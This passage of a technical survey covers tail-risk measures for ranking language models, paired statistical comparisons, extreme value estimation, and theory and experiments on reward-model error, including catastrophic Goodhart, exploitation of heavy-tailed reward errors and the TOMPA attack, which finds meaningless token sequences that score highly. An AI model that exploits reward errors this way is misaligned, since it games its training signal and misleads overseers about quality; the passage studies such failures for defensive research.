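The two rankings have a correlation of 0.99. The one swap, between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may be due to chance. Their CVaRs differ by 0.28, about one standard error, and their means differ by even less relative to the standard error. Detecting a CVaR gap of that size with 80% probability would take about 7,800 prompts. Changing the CVaR level from 0.95 to 0.90 altered the ranking as much as replacing CVaR with the mean.

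These results don't support the claim in Abhishek and colleagues' abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. Among pairs of models whose means are within 10% of each other, the largest ratio between CVaRs is 1.13, for GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Large. Every pair with a twofold difference in CVaR has means that differ by a factor of at least 2.8. The tables for the separate kinds of harm contain no better example of the claimed difference.

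GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth on both the mean and CVaR, although an appendix presents them as a "decision flip", a pair that the two measures rank differently. The 95% interval for the difference between their CVaRs runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so the data do not establish which model has the worse tail.

The study also describes the gaps between models as much larger in CVaR than in the mean. This is true in absolute terms, since the best and worst models differ by 6.7 in CVaR and 2.0 in the mean. But the relative difference is larger in the mean, where the worst model's value is about 14 times the best model's, compared with five times in CVaR. The gap is also about 25 standard errors in the mean and 8 in CVaR, so the mean distinguishes these models more reliably.

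CVaR does help show how concentrated each model's failures are. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total severity comes from its worst 5% of prompts, compared with about a fifth for the two Llama models. Fixing a few dozen cases could therefore remove most of the Claude model's measured harm, while the Llama models' problems are more widespread. These shares depend on the study's logarithmic scale, so they are only a rough guide to actual harm.

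The shares also show a limit of using a fixed level. If all of a model's severity came from its worst 5% of prompts, its CVaR at 0.95 would be exactly 20 times its mean, so the two measures would rank a set of such models identically. As failures become rarer, evaluators will need higher levels, and therefore larger tests, for CVaR to rank models differently from the mean.

There are also two reasons for some caution about Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead. The model was one of the judges, and its low scores may partly reflect refusals. Removing it from the panel produced a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the original.

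All these comparisons include both strong and weak models, which tends to make any two reasonable measures agree. CVaR would be most useful for choosing between models with nearly equal means, but 901 prompts are too few to rank those models' tails.

### Tiers instead of ranks

Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into tiers instead of ranking them in a strict order. They drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of the prompts, used the same samples for every model, and calculated an interval for the difference in CVaR between each pair of models. The interval excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs.

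The paper mentions no correction for testing 55 pairs. If all 11 models had equal tails, about three pairs would appear different by chance at the 95% level. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the models' errors as independent, also finds 44 distinguishable pairs. About 35 remain after a Bonferroni correction. A separate test of prompt-by-prompt differences, which does not focus on the tail, distinguished 48 pairs even after correction.

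Tiers can overlap. By the same rough calculation, without the correction, Qwen3-235B is indistinguishable from both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but those two are distinguishable from each other. An evaluator can handle this by listing, for each model, which others are clearly better and which are clearly worse.

A test may find no difference between two models because it is too small to detect one. The interval for the difference between the two Llama models, for example, runs from −1.4 to 2.4, so the gap could be large in either direction. Abhishek and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that models in the same tier may be treated as interchangeable if nothing else separates them.

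Zhou uses a stricter rule for calling two models equivalent. The evaluator chooses in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and the whole interval must lie within that limit. Among three small models tested on 30,000 prompts each, all three pairs passed for the mean, but only one passed for CVaR at 0.9, even though the limit for CVaR was twice as wide.

### Comparing two models

Both models should answer the same prompts. Wang's study of noise in evaluations recommends paired comparisons in general, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the gain in precision as free. The variance of the difference between two estimates is

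Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so the margin of error shrinks when the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

For the mean, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on every prompt and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n. For CVaR, the evaluator first converts each score s to

VaR + (s − VaR)₊/(1 − β),

using each model's own VaR, and then proceeds in the same way. The average of the converted scores is the model's CVaR. Taking the CVaR of the raw differences would be a mistake, because it measures how badly one model can lose to the other on a prompt, not the gap between their tails.

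Suppose models P and Q each answer 1,000 prompts, and an answer scores 100 if it fails and 0 otherwise. P fails on 40 prompts and Q fails on 30, including 20 prompts on which both fail. VaR at 0.95 is 0 for both models because each fails on less than 5% of prompts. Each failure's score therefore becomes 100/0.05 = 2,000 in the CVaR calculation, and averaging over all 1,000 prompts gives a CVaR of 80 for P and 60 for Q.

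The converted scores differ by 2,000 on 20 prompts, by −2,000 on 10 and by 0 on the rest. Their standard deviation is 346, so the standard error of the CVaR difference is 346/√1,000 = 10.9, and the 95% interval runs from −1 to 41. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to −12 to 52. Both intervals include 0, so neither shows that Q is better, though the paired one comes close.

Pairing helps less when models fail on different prompts. In SHARP's published intervals for the closest pairs, pairing narrowed the margin of error for the CVaR difference by at most about a tenth. This suggests that the worst prompts for one model were often not the worst for another. The theorem behind Nitsure and colleagues' tests assumes independent samples, though an appendix gives a variance adjustment for shared prompts.

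With more than two models, the evaluator must also allow for the number of model pairs. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) notes that comparing many models remains statistically difficult. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) analysed six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and concluded that claims about which model ranks higher hold up only if the analysis accounts for both pairing (the models answer the same questions) and multiple comparisons.

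A practical procedure for comparing models has five steps.

1. Give every model the same prompts and sampling settings.
2. Choose the CVaR level, the pairs to compare and the smallest difference that matters before seeing the results. Comparing each candidate with the current model requires far fewer tests than comparing every pair.
3. Calculate paired intervals for the differences in both the mean and CVaR. Adjust them for the total number of tests.
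4. Report a pair as different if its interval excludes zero, equivalent if the whole interval lies within the chosen limit, and unresolved otherwise. If an interval meets both conditions, describe the difference as real but negligible.
5. Show the mean and CVaR side by side, with the refusal rate and the number of answers in the tail.

If one model has the better mean and the other has a clearly better CVaR, the choice depends on who would bear the losses. If the CVaR estimates are too uncertain to rank the models, the evaluator can choose by the mean or collect more prompts.

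## Why the tail of reward-model error matters in training

The last section compared finished models. During training, the reward model's extreme errors can determine whether higher scores correspond to better answers at all. Let U = V + X be the proxy reward of a response, where V is its utility and X is the reward model's error, and let the starting model's average utility be 0. Training raises the average of U, and the developer hopes that much of the increase comes from V.

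Kwa and colleagues proved six theorems about when this hope is justified. They call it *catastrophic Goodhart* when the average proxy reward grows without limit while average utility stays at the starting model's level. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### A large reward for a small divergence

Theorem 1 shows by construction that, for any starting distribution with a heavy tail and a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as large as we like and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as we like.

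1. Choose a high threshold t and raise the chance of a reward above t to c/t, where c is the gain we want. Scale down the probability of everything else to compensate.
2. The mean rises by at least about c, because a probability of c/t now falls on rewards of at least t.
3. The KL divergence is at most about −(c/t) log P(X > t).
4. In a heavy tail, −log P(X > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. The divergence therefore shrinks to zero as t rises, while the gain stays at c or more.

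Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, a power law with a tail index of 1/3. Only one response in a billion then has an error above 1,000. Raising that chance to one in a thousand, a millionfold increase, requires a KL divergence of 0.001 × log(1,000,000) − 0.001, or about 0.013 nats, using natural logarithms. Errors above 1,000 average 1,500, so the mean error rises by 1.5. The table compares this with an exponential tail, in which the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ.

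| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Power law: cost in nats | Power law: gain | Exponential: cost in nats | Exponential: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Under the power law, the required KL divergence falls towards zero as the threshold t rises. Even a larger gain needs only a small divergence: raising the probability that the error exceeds 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds 150 to the mean with a divergence of 0.003 nats. Under the exponential tail, −log P(X > t) equals t, so the required divergence never falls much below 1 nat.

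When the reward U is heavy-tailed, the usual training objective (the average of U minus β times the KL divergence) has no maximum for any β, so increasing β does not remove the problem.

By contrast, Theorem 2 shows that limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean of a light-tailed quantity, and that this mean returns to its starting value as the divergence goes to zero. At a KL divergence of 0.013 nats, for example, no change of policy could raise the mean of the exponential error by more than about 0.17.

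Theorem 3 extends the first theorem to language models. Because the reward depends only on the finished response, we can choose next-token probabilities that produce any distribution over whole responses, and the divergence stays just as small.

Together these theorems imply catastrophic Goodhart. If utility is light-tailed and the reward model's errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have a very high average reward with almost no divergence. By Theorem 2, these policies can improve utility only slightly. For example, if utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with a divergence of 0.013 nats can improve average utility by at most 0.16.

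Such a policy would be hard to recognise from its responses. In the middle row of the table, 999 responses in 1,000 follow the starting model's distribution, so a test of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of including an extreme one. In the last row, that chance is 0.1%.

No language model strictly meets the conditions. A model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and their tail cannot be heavy. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The gain is then limited but can still be far too large for the penalty to prevent.

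### When the error is light-tailed and independent of utility

Theorem 4 is the favourable result. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average utility of the best policy grows without bound as β goes to zero.

The last step of the printed proof appears to be circular, but the result follows from a short argument. The best policy multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, e^(X/β) does not affect the distribution of V, so utility rises exactly as it would if the reward model made no errors.

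Suppose V is normal with a variance of 1 and X is normal with a variance of 4. The best policy then has an average utility of 1/β and an average error of 4/β. Four fifths of the apparent improvement is error, but average utility still grows as β decreases.

The theorem requires slightly lighter tails than its wording suggests. If the proxy reward has an exactly exponential tail with a mean of 1, the objective has no maximum when β is 1 or less. Normal tails do not cause this problem.

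### Selecting the responses with the highest scores

A developer can also optimise by sampling many responses and keeping only those that score above a threshold. Theorems 5 and 6 cover this method, again assuming that V and X are independent.

Theorem 5 applies when the error has a heavy tail that meets a mild regularity condition and the tail of utility is lighter by more than a factor of t. As the score threshold for selecting responses rises, the average utility of the selected responses returns to the average for all responses, because a very high score almost always comes from one extreme error in an otherwise ordinary response. Theorem 6 applies when the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and utility has no upper limit. In that case, the average utility of the selected responses grows without bound as the threshold rises.

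The next table gives average utility after selection when V is normal with variance 1. The power-law error is the one used above, and the normal error has variance 4.

| Minimum proxy reward | Average utility, power-law error | Average utility, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 20 |

With the power-law error, mild selection works about as well as it does with the normal error, but strong selection eliminates the benefit. A developer who tested only mild selection would not see this loss.

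### Whether training would find such a policy

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that harmful policies exist, but training may not reach them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence will both grow during training, so utility could grow too. They are less optimistic about training with a fixed limit on the divergence. In their informal model, a policy can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error and how large that error is. Once the average reward is large, lowering the quality of ordinary answers reduces it only a little, while exploiting errors less often reduces it a lot, so the policy uses its limited divergence to exploit errors.

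Training must also sample the extreme responses before it can favour them. In the power-law example, a run that samples ten million responses has only a 1% chance of producing at least one with an error above 1,000.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a theoretical reason why rare errors may do little damage. They studied policy gradient, the usual family of training methods, which adjusts the model to raise the average reward. The direct push on a response is proportional to its current probability. Therefore, if the proxy and true rewards differ only on sufficiently improbable responses, training on either one for a given length of time produces almost the same policy.

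This result holds even when the algorithm takes every possible response into account, so it does not depend on unlucky sampling. But it assumes a simple type of model, a single prompt and rewards between −1 and 1, which excludes an error of 1,000. The probability it allows for the faulty responses also shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

Shang and colleagues add that some reward-model errors help training. Training can stall on mediocre answers that are much more probable than excellent ones, and a reward model that underrates the mediocre answers can prevent this. The effect of an error therefore depends on the starting model and the training algorithm as well as its size.

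### When error depends on utility

Theorems 1 to 3 make no assumption about how error and utility are related. Theorems 4 to 6 assume they are independent, and this assumption has been the most disputed part of the work since its first version, the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023). Thomas and Kwa acknowledge in the post that independence fails in practice. Ambitious plans, for example, tend to have larger effects and to be harder to judge, so utility and error both vary more among them. The opposite can also happen, as with formal proofs, which a computer can easily check.

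A review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls it implausible that a proxy's error is independent of true value, because a proxy usually fails when circumstances change. For example, smiles are a good sign of happiness, but they would stop being one if someone filled the world with smiling dummies. Similarly, a human expert can judge an ordinary research proposal, but perhaps not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In such cases the error is concentrated in particular kinds of response, some of which may be very bad.

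Thomas and Kwa told another reader, who had objected to the word "catastrophic", that they assumed error and utility were independent to show that optimisation can fail even then. This is a reasonable defence of the assumption in Theorem 5, where independence makes the failure more surprising, but not in Theorems 4 and 6, which offer reassurance only when independence holds.

That reader objected that a model no better than its starting point has done no new harm. The authors replied that they were echoing "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for losing a skill completely, and that alignment training with no effect would itself be a bad outcome. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use clearer terms. Catastrophic Goodhart fits their *weak* Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the true goal, rather than their *strong* law, in which it is harmful.

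If the reward model's error is independent of utility, selecting responses above a threshold cannot cause the strong kind, because a more useful response needs less error to pass. If error depends on utility, even bounded errors on a few responses can cause it. Suppose that 1% of responses are harmful, with a utility of −10, and that the reward model's error on these is +100 or −100 with equal probability. It scores all other responses correctly, at about 0. Every response with a score above 50 is then harmful, even though the average error is zero at every level of utility and the errors have a hard upper limit, which is the lightest kind of tail.

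Kwa and colleagues give a subtler counterexample. Utility is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If the error had the same distribution at every level of utility, average utility would grow without bound as the threshold rose. It doesn't here, because the best responses have no error. A score above 10 requires either a utility above 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³, or an ordinary response with a large error, which is far more likely.

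The paper states that average utility tends to 0 in this example. The limit should be 1, because responses with a utility near 1 need slightly less error to pass. The conclusion still holds, because utility stops growing either way.

Dependence between error and utility may also explain a result that Kwa and colleagues cite from an earlier study by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which true quality fell when training optimized too hard against small reward models. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed, so if the errors had also been independent of utility, quality should have kept rising. They suggest that responses with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. A light tail therefore removes one cause of failure, but quality can still fall for other reasons.

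### Accuracy among the highest-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analysed a case in which error depends entirely on utility. They assume that the utilities of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model only reorders them. An answer's proxy reward is then its rank, u. After training with a KL penalty, average utility is

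∫ v(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

where v(u) is the true utility of the answer at rank u. The exponential weight makes the highest ranks count most. At β = 0.1, which corresponds to a divergence of 1.3 nats, the top tenth of the ranking supplies 63% of the trained model's answers and the bottom half supplies 0.7%.

A correct ranking raises average utility from 0.5 to 0.90. Average utility is still 0.90 if the reward model reverses the order of the bottom half, but only 0.60 if it reverses the top half instead, and this lower figure falls towards 0.5 as the penalty weakens. This failure doesn't require extreme errors, since no error can exceed 0.5. The analysis does not cover the danger of a reward far outside the normal range, because its reward model can only reorder the answers.

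The starting model rarely produces excellent answers from which a reward model could learn, so the team used strong answers from other models to write *rubrics*, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 compared two strong answers and added criteria that distinguished them. A smaller model then checked each new answer against the list, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met.

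The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. The table shows the win rates on medical prompts and the accuracy of each kind of rubric. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where the answers came from a wider set of strong models.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate after training | Rubric accuracy, better answers | Rubric accuracy, weaker answers |
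|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs of great and diverse answers | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers is better. It can fall below 50% because ties count as errors. The researchers measured it on 1,000 random prompts from the training set.

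The comparison between the two single-pair rubrics is the most informative. Great answers made the rubric more accurate on better answers and slightly less accurate on weaker ones, and training improved. This fits the theory, although the 3.6-point difference in accuracy on better answers is less than two standard errors if we treat the two measurements as independent. The last two rows fit less well, because the diverse answers improved the win rate while accuracy on better answers fell slightly.

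In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on diverse rubrics declined much later. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which may inflate the win rates. However, scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts.

### Clipping the reward

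The simplest protection against heavy-tailed error is to cap the reward. If no response can score more than 10 points above average, raising the probability of the highest-scoring responses by 0.001 adds at most 0.01 points to the average.

Limiting rewards can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where large gains and losses are real and matter. Suppose a trade earns $1,000 with 99% probability and loses $1 million otherwise. The expected loss is $9,010. If the developer clips rewards at $1,000 in both directions, the trade appears to earn $980 on average. Clipping is safer when the size of an extreme reward carries little information, as in the Atari games where researchers routinely clip score changes.

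### Rényi penalties

Another approach is to keep the reward and change the penalty. KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of how much more probable each response has become, so a millionfold increase counts as only 13.8. The Rényi divergence of order α uses a power of the ratio instead:

D_α(P‖Q) = [1/(α − 1)] log E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

Here Q is the starting model's distribution, P is the trained model's, and E_Q is an average over the starting model's responses. As α approaches 1, the formula gives the KL divergence. At α = 2, the three power-law policies in the first table have divergences of 4.6, 6.9 and 13.8 nats. The divergence now rises with the threshold, so searching further into the tail no longer helps.

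The second-order divergence also limits how much training can raise the average reward. If the starting rewards have a standard deviation of s and the divergence is D, their mean can rise by at most s√(e^D − 1). For the power-law error, capping the divergence at 0.1 nats limits the gain to about 0.28. This limit requires a finite variance, so it does not apply when the tail index is 0.5 or more. Limits based on higher-order divergences can allow heavier tails.

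*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy that maximises reward under a limit on Rényi divergence of order α. The policy gives no probability to responses whose reward U is below some cut-off r₀, and multiplies the original probability of each other response by a factor proportional to (U − r₀)^(1/(α−1)). Suppose two equally probable responses score 10 and 1,000 points above the cut-off. The second becomes 100 times as probable as the first when α = 2, and 1.7 times as probable when α = 10. Under a KL penalty with β = 10, it would become e⁹⁹ times as probable.

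They also proved an upper bound on the rise in average reward for tails that fall like e^(−t^θ), including the heavy-tailed cases with θ below 1. The theorem does not cover power laws, which have even heavier tails. The bound is also very loose. With θ = 0.5 and order 2, it allows a rise of about 335 times the reward's scale even when the policy is identical to the starting model and the true rise is zero.

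A more basic limitation is that the theorem restricts the proxy reward but does not guarantee any utility. For example, best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, cannot make any response more than n times as probable, so its Rényi divergence is small. But with the power-law error above, keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives lower average utility than keeping the best of 36. The first is roughly like requiring a score of 10, and the second is roughly like requiring a score of 4.

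A comment under the 2023 post cites a result that does address utility. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proved in 2025 that the gap between proxy and true reward is bounded if the two are sufficiently correlated under the starting policy and the chi-squared divergence (equivalent to the Rényi divergence of order 2) is limited. According to the comment, limiting this divergence will probably be useful only when the starting model is already capable, because the limit prevents training from making any outcome enormously more likely.

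### Experiments with Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on scores from a small reward model. A stronger reward model, not used in training, judged the results. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each standardised score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. At the eighth power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. They used penalties of every whole order from 1 (the KL penalty) to 10, with β fixed at 1, and trained for up to 1,500 steps.

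With the transformed rewards and a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. At orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score generally rose and then levelled off.

This result is encouraging, but the comparison favours the higher orders. For a given policy, the Rényi divergence never falls as the order increases, so a β of 1 penalises the policy more at order 10 than at order 1. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse. A fair test would tune β separately for each order, or compare models that had moved equally far from the starting point.

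The training method also makes it harder to attribute the collapse to extreme rewards. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, which in this case compared four answers to each prompt. GRPO usually divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so no answer in a group of four can score more than about 1.7 standard deviations above average. If the experiment used this form, a reward of 6,561 had little more influence than a much smaller one. The transformation would still have made each comparison depend mostly on the most extreme answer and removed much of the information about ordinary ones.

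A second experiment added heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards. Scores from the stronger model stayed stable at orders 2 to 10, but the researchers did not test a KL penalty for comparison. The noise also averages to zero for every response, so a model gains nothing from it in the long run by favoring particular responses. The experiment therefore tests resistance to noisy training more than resistance to exploitable errors.

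In the last experiment, the heavy tail arose by itself, through an attack called TOMPA. The attack feeds the numerical codes of a model's tokens directly into a reward model, which may map them to different text. The attacking model can then find meaningless sequences that score highly. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way on 5,000 prompts, with a KL penalty and with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. A separate reward model scored the decoded text.

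Under the KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the target reward kept rising while the separate model's score rose and then fell. Under the Rényi penalties, the tail was lighter, especially at order 4, and both scores rose together and then levelled off. The fixed β of 1 again made the higher-order penalties stricter. Neither reward model received the original prompt, so their scores do not measure whether the answers were relevant to it. The experiment is evidence that training can find extreme reward errors when it can search for them directly, but it is weaker evidence that a Rényi penalty is the best defence.

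## Estimating a tail index

The danger from reward-model error depends on how its distribution behaves at values that a sample rarely reaches. Describing that part of the distribution requires extrapolating from the largest few dozen or few hundred observations. This is reasonable because extreme value theory proves that most tails, far enough out, follow one family of curves. The tail index ξ is the shape parameter of that family.

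### The generalized Pareto distribution

*Weak Limits of Residual Life Times* (de Haan, 1971) illustrates the idea with a light bulb that has already burned for t hours. If lifetimes are exponential, the bulb's remaining life has the same distribution at every age. For other lifetimes the distribution changes with age, but de Haan proved that, if lifetimes have no upper limit, the rescaled remaining life can converge only to an exponential or a power-law distribution as t grows.

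The same reasoning applies to severity scores if a high threshold u takes the place of the bulb's age. The remaining life then corresponds to the exceedance S − u of a score S that has passed u. Balkema and de Haan, in *Residual Life Time at Great Age* (1974), and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, established the general theorem, which also covers tails with an upper limit. As u rises towards the highest possible score, the distribution of exceedances approaches a *generalized Pareto distribution* (GPD):

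P(S − u > y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is a scale that depends on u. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, no exceedance can be larger than −σ/ξ.

| Tail index | Familiar distributions in this class | Chance that an exceedance is larger than 10σ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Pareto, Cauchy, Student's t | 1 in 36 if ξ = 0.5 |
| Zero | Exponential, normal, lognormal | 1 in 22,000 |
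| Negative | Uniform, beta | None if ξ = −1, where the limit is σ |

McNeil and Frey (1999) note in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series* that the theorem covers essentially all the common continuous distributions. However, it doesn't apply to a judge's whole-number scores from 1 to 10. Above a threshold of 9, every exceedance is 1, and a GPD cannot put all its probability on one value.

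Much of this literature calls a tail "heavy" only if ξ is positive, a narrower definition than Kwa and colleagues use. An estimate of ξ near zero therefore does not rule out the kind of error that defeats a KL penalty.

### Peaks over threshold

The *peaks-over-threshold* method fits a GPD to the observations above a chosen threshold. In *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, Alexander McNeil applied it to 2,156 Danish fires from 1980 to 1990 that each cost more than a million kroner. An evaluator can follow the same steps with severity scores after choosing a scale, because the scale can affect ξ.

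1. Plot the average exceedance against the threshold. If exceedances over u follow a GPD with ξ below 1, the average exceedance over any higher threshold v is [σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ). The plot should therefore be a straight line, which rises if ξ is positive, stays level if ξ is zero and falls if ξ is negative. The Danish plot rises and straightens out above 10 million kroner.
2. Choose the threshold. At 10 million kroner, 109 fires remain.
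3. Estimate ξ and σ by *maximum likelihood*, which selects the values that make the observed exceedances most probable. In practice a computer minimises k log σ + (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ), where y₁ to y_k are the k exceedances. For the Danish fires, ξ is 0.50 and σ is 7.0.
4. Check the fit. A *quantile plot* sets the sorted exceedances against the values that the fitted curve predicts, and the points should lie close to a straight line. Zhou adds the Anderson–Darling test, which measures the distance between the data and the curve with extra weight on the extremes. With few exceedances, this test can easily miss a poor fit.
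5. Repeat the fit at other thresholds. If the GPD is a good description, the estimates of ξ should stay about the same, because raising the threshold changes σ but not ξ.

Smith (1987), in *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions*, worked out how accurate such fits are. If ξ is above −0.5, its standard error in large samples is about

(1 + ξ)/√k.

For the Danish fit this is 1.5/√109 = 0.14, so the 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0.22 to 0.78. McNeil repeated the fit at several thresholds. The last two columns give the losses that one fire in 1,000 and one in 10,000 should exceed. All amounts are in millions of kroner.

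| Threshold | Exceedances | ξ | Standard error | 1-in-1,000 loss | 1-in-10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 532 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 129 | 603 |
| 4 | 362 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 147 | 770 |
| 5 | 254 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 122 | 524 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 95 | 306 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 103 | 477 |

A lower threshold supplies more data, which reduces the standard error, but it also includes scores that are not extreme enough for the theorem to apply, which biases the estimate. McNeil and Frey call the choice of threshold "the most important implementation issue" in the field, while Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005), in *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method*, say that results are often robust to it. For the Danish fires, the intervals for ξ overlap at all five thresholds, yet the estimated 1-in-10,000 loss varies by a factor of 2.5.

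Fitting a single curve to all the losses has the same problem. A lognormal curve gives a 1-in-10,000 loss of 239 million kroner, and an ordinary Pareto curve gives 1,453 million. Each curve has to fit the many small fires as well as the few large ones, and neither fits the large ones well.

A single observation can also change the estimates substantially. The most expensive fire cost 263 million kroner. When McNeil removed it and kept the threshold at 10 million, ξ fell from 0.50 to 0.39 and the 1-in-1,000 loss fell from 95 to 77 million. Adding an imaginary fire of 350 million raised them to 0.60 and 118 million. He advises checking that the largest observations are accurate and not discarding them as outliers. This is another reason to read a model's worst-scored answers first.

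Most language-model tests are small by these standards. A test of 1,000 answers leaves 50 above the 95% quantile, which gives a standard error of 0.14 if ξ is zero and 0.21 if it is 0.5. Such a test could not reliably distinguish an exponential tail from one with an index of 0.25, and comparing two models takes even more data. The formula also requires the exceedances to be independent, but answers to the same prompt usually are not.

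### The Hill estimator

Hill (1975) proposed a simpler method for tails that follow a power law beyond some point, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Let X₁ be the largest observation, X₂ the second largest and so on. The estimate of ξ from the k largest is

H = (1/k) × [log(X₁/X_{k+1}) + log(X₂/X_{k+1}) + … + log(X_k/X_{k+1})].

Suppose ten answers have severity scores of 12, 100, 8, 25, 60, 5, 20, 10, 40 and 16.

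1. Sort them from the largest down: 100, 60, 40, 25, 20, 16, 12, 10, 8, 5.
2. Choose k. With k = 4, the fifth-largest score, 20, serves as the threshold.
3. Divide the four largest scores by 20, which gives 5, 3, 2 and 1.25.
4. Take natural logarithms: 1.61, 1.10, 0.69 and 0.22.
5. Average them: 3.62/4 = 0.91.

The method works because, under an exact power law, the logarithm of the ratio of a score to the threshold has an exponential distribution with mean ξ. The average of these logarithms therefore estimates ξ. An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, so the standard error is about ξ/√k, or 0.91/2 = 0.45 in this example.

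To choose k, analysts draw a *Hill plot*, which shows the estimate for every k, and look for a level stretch. For the ten scores, the estimates from k = 1 to k = 9 are 0.51, 0.66, 0.91, 0.91, 0.95, 1.08, 1.11, 1.19 and 1.53. The plot is nearly level from k = 3 to k = 5, at a little over 0.9, and then climbs as ordinary scores enter the calculation. With only ten scores, a level stretch could easily be due to chance.

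Real plots are often harder to read. In *How to Make a Hill Plot*, Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000) drew one for 5,000 simulated observations with a true index of 5, and that value is almost impossible to find in it. A logarithmic scale for k helps because it gives more room to the estimates that use only the most extreme observations. They proved that this version stays near the true value for more of its width unless the data come from an almost exact Pareto distribution, in which case the ordinary plot is better. Since nobody knows in advance which case applies, they recommend drawing both.

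The balance between bias and variance has a simple form for the Hill estimator. Write α for 1/ξ, and suppose that

P(S > x) ≈ c x^(−α) (1 + d x^(−β)),

where the term in d measures the departure from an exact power law and β determines how quickly it fades. According to *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator*, the bias shrinks like u^(−β) as the threshold rises, while the variance grows like u^α/n. At the best threshold, the mean squared error is proportional to n^(−2β/(α+2β)). If α is 2 and β is 1, this is 1/√n, so halving the typical error takes 16 times as many observations. It would take four times as many if the power law were exact. The best k also grows only in proportion to √n, so most of the additional observations never enter the estimate.

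For the same k, the Hill estimator's standard error is ξ/(1 + ξ) times that of the GPD fit, or a third as large when ξ = 0.5. The Hill estimator is more precise because it assumes more about the tail, but its bias can be larger when that assumption is wrong. Smith found that his own estimator, based on the GPD, often performed better overall.

### When the Hill estimate is wrong

Every score above the threshold gives a ratio greater than 1, which has a positive logarithm. The Hill estimate is therefore positive for any data, including data from a tail with a hard upper limit. The table shows the value it approaches as the sample grows, if k always covers the top 5%, or the top 0.1%, of the observations.

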